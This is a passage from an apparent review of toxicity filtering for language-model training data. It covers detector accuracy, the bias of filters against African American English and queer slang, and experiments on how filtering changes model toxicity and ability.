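- sexual content, where health advice is topical and pornography is toxic;
- illegal activities, where a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical and a guide to fraud is toxic;
- self-inflicted harm, where a recovery programme is topical and a page that romanticises suicide is toxic.

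To build a test set, they had GPT-4o search a million random Common Crawl pages for anything remotely related to these harms. From the 50,000 or so pages it found, they chose examples covering all the harms, then added some pages unrelated to any of them. Two experts independently labelled the resulting 491 pages and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

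The team then wrote a longer prompt, called TTP, that asks GPT-4o to classify a page. On the human-labelled pages, TTP had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic text. Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. To get around Perspective's length limit, the team split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score.

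The comparison favours TTP in two ways. Perspective was not meant to find health misinformation or guides to buying drugs, and the team had refined TTP to do well on this collection of pages. But TTP also had higher recall on a separate set of 1,680 sentences from OpenAI, which covers only sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Its recall was 0.91, compared with 0.55 for Perspective, though its precision was lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.82.

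TTP also depends heavily on the model that runs it. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% of the toxic pages in the human-labelled set and Gemma 2 found 23%. A team that switches models needs to test the prompt again.

### How much toxic text the prompt found

Mendu and colleagues ran TTP on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages in each class. A page can be toxic in more than one way.

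| Class | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| **Any toxic content** | 4.1 | 2.11 | 3.9 |
| **Any topical content** | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

Sexual content is much rarer in C4 and FineWeb than in the raw crawl, as one would expect from a word list and an adult-site blocklist. Hate and ideological harm are slightly more common, probably because general cleaning removes many shopping pages and so raises the share of news and discussion. Cleaning also raises the share of topical pages, which outnumber toxic pages in FineWeb by almost three to one. A filter that can't tell the two apart would therefore delete a lot of journalism and health advice.

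These percentages are what TTP flagged, and the true amounts could be higher or lower. If π is the true toxic share, then

flagged share = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the detector flags. With a recall of 0.79 and no false positives, a flagged share of 4.1% would mean that 5.2% of Common Crawl is toxic. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 2%, the toxic share would be 2.7%. The comparison between corpora is probably more reliable than the individual figures, although the false-positive rate may differ among the three.

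### HarmFormer and its test labels

GPT-4o is too expensive to run on a whole crawl, so Mendu and colleagues distilled TTP into HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters that takes up to 1,024 tokens of input. They trained it on about 253,000 pages labelled with TTP and tested it on other pages labelled the same way. A high test score therefore means that HarmFormer reproduces the prompt's labels, which may differ from people's judgments.

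| Toxic content | TTP's recall against human labels | TTP's F1 | HarmFormer's recall against TTP's labels | HarmFormer's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any toxic content | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

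HarmFormer is good at finding sexual content but misses more than half of the pages that TTP labelled as toxic for hate and violence. TTP itself missed 39% of the human-labelled toxic pages in that category, so HarmFormer learned from unreliable labels. For self-inflicted harm, HarmFormer agrees with TTP more closely than TTP agrees with the experts, so it has probably learned some of TTP's mistakes. However, the human test for self-inflicted harm included only 12 toxic pages.

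The OpenAI sentences are a more independent test because their labels didn't come from TTP. HarmFormer had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.84 on them. It found many more of the toxic sentences than Perspective did, but more than a third of the sentences it flagged were harmless.

Mendu and colleagues also used TTP to classify text written by language models. They collected 10,376 snippets from web pages and had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue the first part of each for 200 tokens. TTP labelled 26.7% of the results as toxic. The rate was 76% after toxic openings and 12% after safe or topical ones. These rates leave out any kind of toxic text that TTP misses, as do the counts of web pages.

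### Why detectors miss hate, reports and long pages

Unlike pornography, hateful writing often has no distinctive vocabulary. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which a reader can recognise only with background knowledge. An essay that calls an ethnic group a "demographic problem" may contain no word that a classifier has learned to associate with abuse. Perspective also tends to label counterspeech as hateful, because people who answer an insult often repeat it.

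News reports cause the same confusion. When a newspaper quotes a politician's racist speech, the page contains the speech but doesn't endorse it. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false positives were reports of this kind. TTP also had trouble with them, which helps explain its weak results on hate and violence.

Most detectors process only part of a long page. HateBERT's limit is 512 tokens, so it misses abuse near the end of a long forum thread. Splitting the page into pieces solves that problem but gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, as in the example with 50 sentences. Doubling HarmFormer's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 score only from 0.83 to 0.85. Training data mattered much more. Retraining HateBERT on the team's labels, with the same length limit, raised its score on these web pages from 0.39 to 0.81.

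Coverage outside English is patchy. Perspective supports 18 languages but works better in some than in others. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Detoxify covers seven languages, and Mendu and colleagues worked only in English. The Apertus team filtered nine languages for toxicity, while the multilingual corpus it started from contains 1,811.

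Several kinds of detector can miss the same text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) applied the Shutterstock list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's fastText classifier and HateBERT to sentences from Common Crawl. They then ran MD-Judge, a larger model for checking chatbots, on 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged. It labelled 2,948 of them as toxic or as harmful in how they represent people. MD-Judge also makes mistakes, so these are disagreements between detectors rather than confirmed misses.

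### Why precision falls on the open web

A detector that does well on a test set can still delete more harmless pages than toxic ones on the web, because toxic pages are rare there. Suppose a crawl has a million pages, of which 40,000 are toxic, close to the share that TTP found in Common Crawl. A detector with HarmFormer's recall of 0.81 finds 32,400 of them and misses 7,600. How many of the other 960,000 pages it deletes depends on its false-positive rate:

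| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages removed | 32,400 | 32,400 |
| Toxic pages missed | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Harmless pages removed | 9,600 | 48,000 |
| Precision on this crawl | 77% | 40% |
| Precision if half the pages were toxic | 99% | 94% |

The last row shows what the same detector would score on a balanced test set. The detector treats each page the same way, but a balanced set has far fewer harmless pages for each toxic one, so there are fewer false alarms.

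This makes HarmFormer's reported precision of 0.88 hard to interpret. The team left out most of the safe pages to balance the classes more evenly. If half of the test pages were toxic, a precision of 0.88 would imply a false-positive rate of 11%, and the precision on this crawl would be only 23%. The real figure is probably higher, because the test contains unusually many topical pages, which are easier to mistake for toxic ones than a typical shopping page.

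For individual harms, the problem is worse. At the rate TTP found in Common Crawl, a million pages include about 2,000 that are toxic for hate and violence. A detector with a recall of 0.44 finds 880 of them. If it also wrongly flags just 1% of the other pages, that adds 9,980, so only 8% of the pages the filter deletes are toxic for hate and violence.

Researchers have good reason to use test sets with extra toxic pages, because at the rates TTP found, a random sample of 491 web pages would contain only about 20 toxic pages, and only one for hate and violence. But a developer can measure precision on the web by having people read a random sample of flagged pages. Recall is harder to measure because, in the example with a 1% false-positive rate, someone would have to read about 126 unflagged pages to find each toxic page the filter missed.

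Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues did something similar with 500 sentences. Two linguistics students decided whether to remove each one, and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. One of these, flagged by Dolma's classifier, described how doctors examine warts. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the detectors disagreed, so the figure isn't an estimate of precision on the web. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. The filters' mistakes also affect some social groups more than others.

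A second check can remove many false alarms with modest extra computation. Arnett and colleagues use Celadon to flag suspicious passages, then recheck those passages with Llama. In the example with a 5% false-positive rate, Llama would check only 80,400 of the million pages. At the speeds they measured, the two steps would take less than 4 chip-hours, compared with 34 for running Llama on everything. But the 7,600 toxic pages that the first detector missed would never reach Llama. To catch more of them, the developer would have to lower the first detector's threshold, which would also send more harmless pages to Llama.

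## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters make more mistakes with some people's writing than with others'. A quality filter gives a low score to pages that don't resemble its reference text, and a toxicity filter may delete a page for containing words that often appear in abuse. Researchers rarely know who wrote a web page, so most infer the author's background from a location, a self-description or the dialect of the text.

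### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 quality classifier, which gives high scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and articles shared on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School papers suit this test because they are the same kind of publication, and each school's address links its articles to census data.

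The team averaged each school's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −0.069 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +0.059 |
| Local homes worth twice as much | +0.010 |
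| Twice as many students | +0.006 |
| Public instead of private | +0.015 |

Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. Another school of the same size and type is in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $150,000. The regression predicts that the urban school's articles will score higher by 0.069 + 0.4 × 0.059 + 2 × 0.010, or about 0.11. Under The Pile's random rule, an article that scores 0.31 has a 21% chance of staying, and one that scores 0.20 has a 17% chance. The effect is modest, and the features together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

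Subject and style probably account for part of the gap. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 0.25 higher. Doubling an article's length added 0.09, while using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 0.05. The regression on schools didn't include these features, so it can't show how much of the difference between rich and poor areas comes from what students write about.

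Schools with more money may simply publish better articles, so Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with other measures of good writing. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets had similar scores. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' was only 0.12. The filter's scores depended much more on the exam question, and essays about advertising scored far higher than essays about group travel. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. These comparisons show that the score is a poor measure of accuracy or skill, though they don't prove that the school articles were equally well written.

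### Ten filters and the people behind the pages

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected "about" pages, where people and organisations describe themselves, from 10.3 million websites. They used these pages to identify each site's topic and, where possible, its owner's occupation and country. They then applied ten filters to another page from each site: five models that score quality, the set of Gopher rules, and four language identifiers.

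The Gopher rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. They also removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 16% of counsellors'. Many of the low-scoring pages were product listings that probably relied on pictures, which text extraction discards.

The quality models' scores depended heavily on their reference text. Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the 10% of pages that each model scored highest, so a group treated like any other would keep about 10% of its pages. The GPT-3-style classifier kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia kept about a third of those by composers, conductors and sopranos. When the team instead removed the 10% of pages that the GPT-3-style classifier scored lowest, home inspectors lost 33% of their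 pages.

Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five quality models. Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no significant link between a page's score and its country's economic output, and the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages.

Language identification produced the clearest regional differences. CLD2, a language identifier that The Pile's developers used, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the East Asian pages were in English but contained local names that language identifiers mistook for another language, and others mixed English and Chinese. The gap may be larger, because the study included only pages that another language identifier had already rated as more likely than not to be English.

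### What C4's word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compares C4 with a version built without its obscenity rule to see what the rule removes. The rule deleted about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The deleted pages were more than three times as long as the others on average, perhaps because a long page has more chances to contain a word on the rule's blocklist.

The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Largely sexual groups contained only 31% of the pages, while others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The rule was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 pages containing the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sample was therefore the kind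 of text the rule was meant to catch, but the rule also deleted pages about same-sex marriage.

They also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets from known locations. African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly.

| Dialect the model assigned | Pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
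| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

After the word-list filter, African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages in C4. Most of the shortage must come from C4's other rules or from a lack of such writing in the crawl. If 58% of the pages in African American English survived the word list, such pages made up only about 0.11% of the corpus before the list removed any.

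Stranisci and Hardmeier found that every word list and toxicity classifier they tested removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. The sample leaves out sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages aren't removal rates for all mentions.

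### African American English in newer corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, their term for African American English, in 12 open corpora. Its share ranged from 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, to 0.007% in the first RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which they included for comparison, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of their estimate for FineWeb. The educational filter therefore seems to remove nearly all of the small amount in FineWeb.

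The researchers then tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web text in African American English and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to the African American English text. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference text. At least four of the five filters that prompt a large language model showed the gap. The researchers didn't match the texts by subject, and those in African American English were about a third shorter on average, so dialect may not explain the whole difference.

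Much of the African American English that survives filtering is not authentic. Three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics or language technology examined 1,054 texts from C4 that the dialect model had selected. Among the texts in the filtered corpus that contained features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-generated, and others were corporate posts or forum comments that exaggerated the dialect. About 12% of the selected pages in filtered C4 shared phrases of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech.

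The annotators thought that a quarter of the surviving texts reinforced stereotypes. This figure is weak evidence, since they agreed no more often than chance would predict. The word list had at least reduced the share of such texts. It also changed the grammar of the sample, making the omission of "is", as in "he running", much rarer relative to other features.

The native speakers' judgments also cast doubt on the earlier estimate that the word list removed 42% of African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the pages that the model rated 50% to 60% likely to be African American English, and in 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore applies to pages that the model labelled as African American English, and the rate for authentic writing could be higher or lower.

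### How a word comes to count as toxic

Suppose a classifier's training data has 10,000 comments, and 50 of them contain the word "queer". In 40 of these the writer uses it as an insult, and in the other 10 people use it to describe themselves. Even if all the labels are correct, a simple classifier learns that a comment with this word is toxic four times out of five. It then gives a high toxicity score to "our queer book club meets on Thursday", including on a website where nearly every use of the word is friendly.

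If the developers add 390 friendly examples, only 40 of the 440 comments with the word are toxic, so the word indicates a 9% probability of toxicity instead of 80%. A classifier that reads the whole sentence can learn to tell friendly uses from toxic ones, but it also needs enough friendly examples.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, describe two biases that can lead a classifier to treat a group's language as a sign of toxicity. Sampling bias arises because a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities and therefore mentions them. Annotation bias arises when annotators who don't know African American English mistake harmless comments for abuse.

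*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) tested toxicity classifiers on 3,405 sentences containing queer slang, taken from film and television subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Annotators had judged all of them harmless. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 7.8% of the sentences, and a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%. Reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some other expressions scored just as high, including "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly), which comes from drag culture and has its roots in Black and Latino communities.

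### Detoxified models and minority dialects

Xu and colleagues tested the effects of using such labels to make a model less toxic. They applied four methods to GPT-2. One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two others steered its word choice during generation, using a classifier or a second language model. The last generated ten continuations and returned the one with the lowest toxicity score.

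They used perplexity to measure how badly each model predicted harmless tweets. Steering with a classifier multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority groups. They also compared tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Perplexity on the African American English versions was about three times as high before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with the strongest steering by a second model. That steering is too strong for practical use, but the gap widened steadily as steering got stronger.

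Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets, half in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell further when the tweet was in African American English. The detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject.

None of these methods removes pretraining data, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about toxicity filters. It does show that biased labels can make a model worse at harmless text in a minority dialect. There is more direct evidence about quality filters. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting tweets in African American English than one trained on FineWeb.

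Quality filters may also harm queer slang more than toxicity filters do. Veloso and colleagues studied a model trained on Dolma and found that its ability to predict sentences with a given slang term was significantly related to Dolma's quality scores for those sentences, but not to their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, and they did not train a model without either filter.

### Better classifiers, separate thresholds and rewriting

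One reply to these findings is that developers should fix the classifiers instead of giving up on filtering. Veloso and colleagues tested four classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences containing queer slang. The precision and recall they report imply these rates:

| Classifier | Harmful sentences flagged | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 29% | 6% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxiGen | 55% | 12% |
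| Detoxify | 55% | 13% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 80% | 31% |

The classifiers that find more abuse also flag more harmless text. Adding more harmless examples to the training data and using annotators who know the dialect should reduce this trade-off, but Xu and colleagues note that careful annotation costs more and that methods for correcting biased data were still far from perfect in 2021.

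Larger models don't solve the problem by themselves. Stranisci and colleagues tested three "guardrails", language models with about 8 billion parameters that check chatbots' inputs and outputs. Among sentences that pretraining filters had flagged, the guardrails marked mentions of transgender people as unsafe about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Part of this gap could be justified, because web text about transgender people may include more pornography. However, the two students judged the team's 500-sentence sample, which favoured disputed cases, and would have kept 91% of the sentences in it that the guardrails flagged.

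Another proposal is to set a separate threshold for each community. FineWeb2's developers already adjust their quality rules for each language, but a pipeline can recognise Polish much more reliably than it can identify which community the writer of an English sentence belongs to. In the SLAyiNG project, volunteers and the lead annotator agreed only slightly better than chance on whether a writer belonged to the group that a term described. The dialect model's mistakes on C4 would make it similarly difficult to apply a separate threshold to African American English. A higher threshold for text that mentions a group would also let through more abuse aimed at that group. None of these audits tested separate thresholds, so the argument for them is still theoretical.

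Rewriting a page in standard English could preserve its information and help it pass a quality filter, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that style alone can raise a page's score. But rewriting removes the dialect, so the new version wouldn't help a model understand people who write that way. Veloso and colleagues found that a model predicted standard English versions of slang sentences better than the originals, so the slang is part of what a model needs to learn.

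Developers can also add authentic text after filtering. Veloso and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model further on most of their sentences, and its prediction error on the rest fell from 1.61 to 1.34 bits per byte. The model also became less biased against every group included in a test of bias against queer people. A small amount of suitable text can therefore help, although the test sentences came from the same sources as the training sentences.

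Members of a community don't always want more of their writing added to training data. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting text without consent can threaten people's privacy, and Lucy and colleagues point out that some authors would rather be left out. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A developer might therefore want a model to understand African American English without imitating it.

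## What removing toxic text does to a model

Most developers want a model that recognises abuse without producing it. To find out how a toxicity filter affects each ability, researchers train models on the same corpus with and without the filter. In the main experiment of this kind, published in 2023, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

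### Filtering C4 at different thresholds

Longpre and colleagues started from The Pile and a version of C4 built without its obscenity rule. They removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. They trained every model for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so filtering did not shorten training.

"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts and with prompts that mention genders, races and religions. It tested toxicity identification on three labelled datasets: ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes, and DynaHate, which contains hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. It also tested question answering on 27 datasets. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

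| Documents removed from C4 | Share kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

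The strictest filter cut toxic generation by about half. It reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 41.8% to 19.8%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 84.6% to 55.0%. C4's word list removed 21% of the documents and cut toxic generation by 26%. A threshold of 0.7 achieved about the same reduction but removed only 14% of the documents.

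The loss in toxicity identification was mostly on DynaHate. Toxicity identification is scored as the chance, in percent, that a model rates a random toxic example above a random harmless one. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen. The drop on ToxiGen may have been smaller because Perspective often misses abuse without slurs or swearing, like ToxiGen's, so the filtered corpus probably still contained a lot of it.

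Longpre and colleagues tested an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. It improved the model's identification of toxic text and its question answering, but increased toxic generation. They recommend this filter to developers who want a model to detect toxic text. More generally, they advise developers to prioritize identification during pretraining and reduce toxic generation afterwards.

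The team trained each model only once, so small differences may be noise. The study gives two sets of results for unfiltered C4, which differ by up to 1.9 points on individual identification tests, though their averages are almost the same. The strictest filter cuts toxic generation by about half whichever set is the baseline, but a change of less than 1% in identification is much less certain.

### Why better text can mean more toxic output

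Toxic text is not the same as low-quality text, and filtering for quality can make a model generate more toxic text. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with the PaLM quality classifier, toxic generation rose by 7% to 11% under every filter. The mildest filter removed 9% of the documents and improved question answering by 2.5%. The strictest removed 54%, and the resulting model was still 0.7% better at question answering than the one trained on unfiltered data, and 1.8% better at identifying toxic text.

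Books help explain this because they score high on both quality and toxicity. Suppose a corpus has 10 book-like documents and 90 ordinary web pages, with 4 toxic documents in each group. A quality filter keeps all the book-like documents and half the web pages, including 2 of the toxic pages. The toxic share of the corpus rises from 8% (8 of 100) to 11% (6 of 55), even though the filter didn't select for toxicity.

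This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also raised toxic generation, by about 10%. The increases are also uncertain, because they depend heavily on the prompts about gender, race and religion, and the two results for unfiltered C4 on those prompts differ, at 3.4% and 3.9% toxic continuations. With the higher figure as the baseline, the quality filters raised toxic generation by only 3% to 6%. The experiment is good evidence that a quality filter doesn't make a model less toxic, but weaker evidence that it makes a model much more toxic.

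The quality score also poorly predicted which subjects would benefit from filtering. Academic and biomedical texts score low, yet the mildest filter improved question answering in those fields by about 6%. Question answering about books, which score high, was the only category that got worse under every quality filter, by up to 6.7%.

### Removing books, web pages and other sources

A developer could also avoid toxic text by leaving out the sources that contain the most of it. Longpre and colleagues divided The Pile into nine domains and trained a model without each one. These five had the clearest results or removed the most text:

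| Domain removed | Share of data removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.1% |

Removing books or either kind of web text made the model generate less toxic text, but also made it worse at identifying toxicity. These domains were also among the most useful for question answering, even on subjects that had their own specialised source in the training data. Leaving out Common Crawl lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9%, while leaving out the academic papers raised them by 2.2%. The team suggests that web pages and books cover enough topics to include much of what the specialised sources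 contain.

Dropping a whole domain is an inefficient way to reduce toxicity. Removing the 2.6% of The Pile with toxicity scores above 0.9 reduced toxic generation by 9.2%, which was more than removing every book did, and reduced the model's ability to identify toxic text by only 0.9%.

### Separating less toxicity from less text

A filter that removes toxic documents also leaves a smaller corpus. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of text may explain why their toxicity filters lowered question-answering scores. To separate the two effects, a team needs a third model, trained after removing the same amount of text at random:

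effect of having less text = score after random removal − score with all the text

effect of removing toxic text = score after removing toxic text − score after random removal

If a model scores 60 on a test when trained on the full corpus, 57 when trained without the toxic text, and 58 when trained without a random sample of text, the smaller corpus accounts for 2 of the 3 lost points and the absence of toxic text for 1. The random sample should match the toxic text in number of tokens, not documents, because toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as average. If that ratio holds for the 5% of documents with toxicity scores above 0.9, they contain about 12% of the text.

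Longpre and colleagues did not train such a model, but some of their other results suggest that the amount of text was not the main cause. Removing all the code and mathematics cut The Pile by 19% and barely changed question answering. The inverse filter removed 8% of C4's documents and improved question answering. Training on 185 billion tokens probably requires only a few passes through even the most heavily filtered version of C4, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that text repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh text.

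In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) studied BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has encountered. Their model took about 30 chip-hours to train, so they could train it repeatedly. They used classifiers to find the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.4% of the corpus, and trained one model without them. As a control, they trained another after removing an equal number of harmless sentences.

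Removing toxic sentences and removing harmless ones each lowered performance slightly, by about the same amount, so the loss of text seems to explain the drop. Removing toxic sentences reduced bias substantially, and much more than removing harmless ones did. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a language model instead of deleting them reduced bias only a little.

"Bias" here means preferring a stereotyped sentence to a version that contradicts the stereotype. Trhlik and colleagues did not measure toxic generation, and their model resembles BERT, which fills in missing words instead of writing continuations. Their performance tests mostly covered grammar and basic world knowledge. Abuse often mentions women or minorities, so deleting it probably removes more mentions of these groups than deleting random sentences, as the control did. The loss of those mentions could explain the result on bias.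 A second control that removed harmless sentences about the same groups would show whether removing the abuse itself was responsible.

Another way to lose less text is to target only the passages that make a model toxic, instead of everything that looks toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a behaviour. It identifies individual harmful tokens and suppresses their effect during training. This reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary training, and a much smaller model could find the tokens.

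### Further training on harmless or toxic text

Gehman and colleagues took the pretrained GPT-2 and trained one copy further on harmless documents and another on toxic ones. Both sets came from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The table shows how often at least one continuation was toxic.

| Version of GPT-2 | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 88% |
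| Trained further on harmless text | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| Original, with listed words blocked | 43% | 81% |
| Original, steered by a classifier (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |

Both copies had extra training, so the large gap between them must come from the kind of text. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs reduced toxicity much less, which suggests that the model had learned more than a toxic vocabulary. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, had the lowest toxicity rates. But it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the team generated only 10 per prompt instead of 25. This biases the comparison in PPLM's favour, because fewer continuations mean fewer chances to produce something toxic.

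The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of late training can change how often a model writes toxic text. Even the copy trained further on harmless text had first been trained on the original corpus, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-2 would have been like if it had never been trained on toxic text.

Gehman and colleagues also found some evidence that books make models more toxic. GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model trained on books, produced toxic continuations for 60% of harmless prompts. But the models differ in other ways, so this comparison is much less controlled than an experiment that removes books from The Pile.

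### What filtering does to a model's predictions

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind's researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on their three filtered versions of it. The share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 28% with a filtering threshold of 0.2 and to 17% with a threshold of 0.05.

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. The filter with a threshold of 0.2 raised loss by only 0.03 on documents with toxicity scores below 0.1, but by 0.54 on documents with scores of at least 0.5. The stricter filter, with a threshold of 0.05, raised loss by 0.17 and 0.90 respectively. Removing text at random probably would not have affected toxic documents so much more than harmless ones. The milder filter therefore seems to have done roughly what its designers wanted, while the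 stricter one also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The strictly filtered model had about the same overall loss as an unfiltered model less than a third as large, with 417 million parameters. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, perhaps partly because strict filters remove a lot of fiction. The model was also a slightly worse basis for detecting toxic text, as happened in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues.

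Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Loss also rose more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

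The thresholds in these studies are not comparable. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* removed 15% of C4's documents with a threshold of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39% with a threshold of 0.3, although a higher threshold should remove fewer documents. This is partly because DeepMind's copy of C4 had already been filtered with the word list. The teams may also have scored long documents differently or used different versions of Perspective.

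### Filtering and grading with the same classifier

Both teams used Perspective to filter the training data and to score the models' output, so toxic text that it misses can pass both checks. Suppose an unfiltered model produces 60 crude insults and 40 politely worded racist remarks per thousand continuations, and Perspective detects only the insults. Filtering reduces the insults to 12 and leaves the racist remarks at 40. The measured number of toxic continuations falls by 80%, from 60 to 12, but the true number falls by only 48%, from 100 to 52.

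DeepMind's team knew about this problem. It used a separate classifier to filter a model's output, but it filtered the training data with Perspective because that best matched the automatic test. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model. Versions with lower Perspective scores generally also got lower toxicity ratings from people, so the reduction in toxicity was real.

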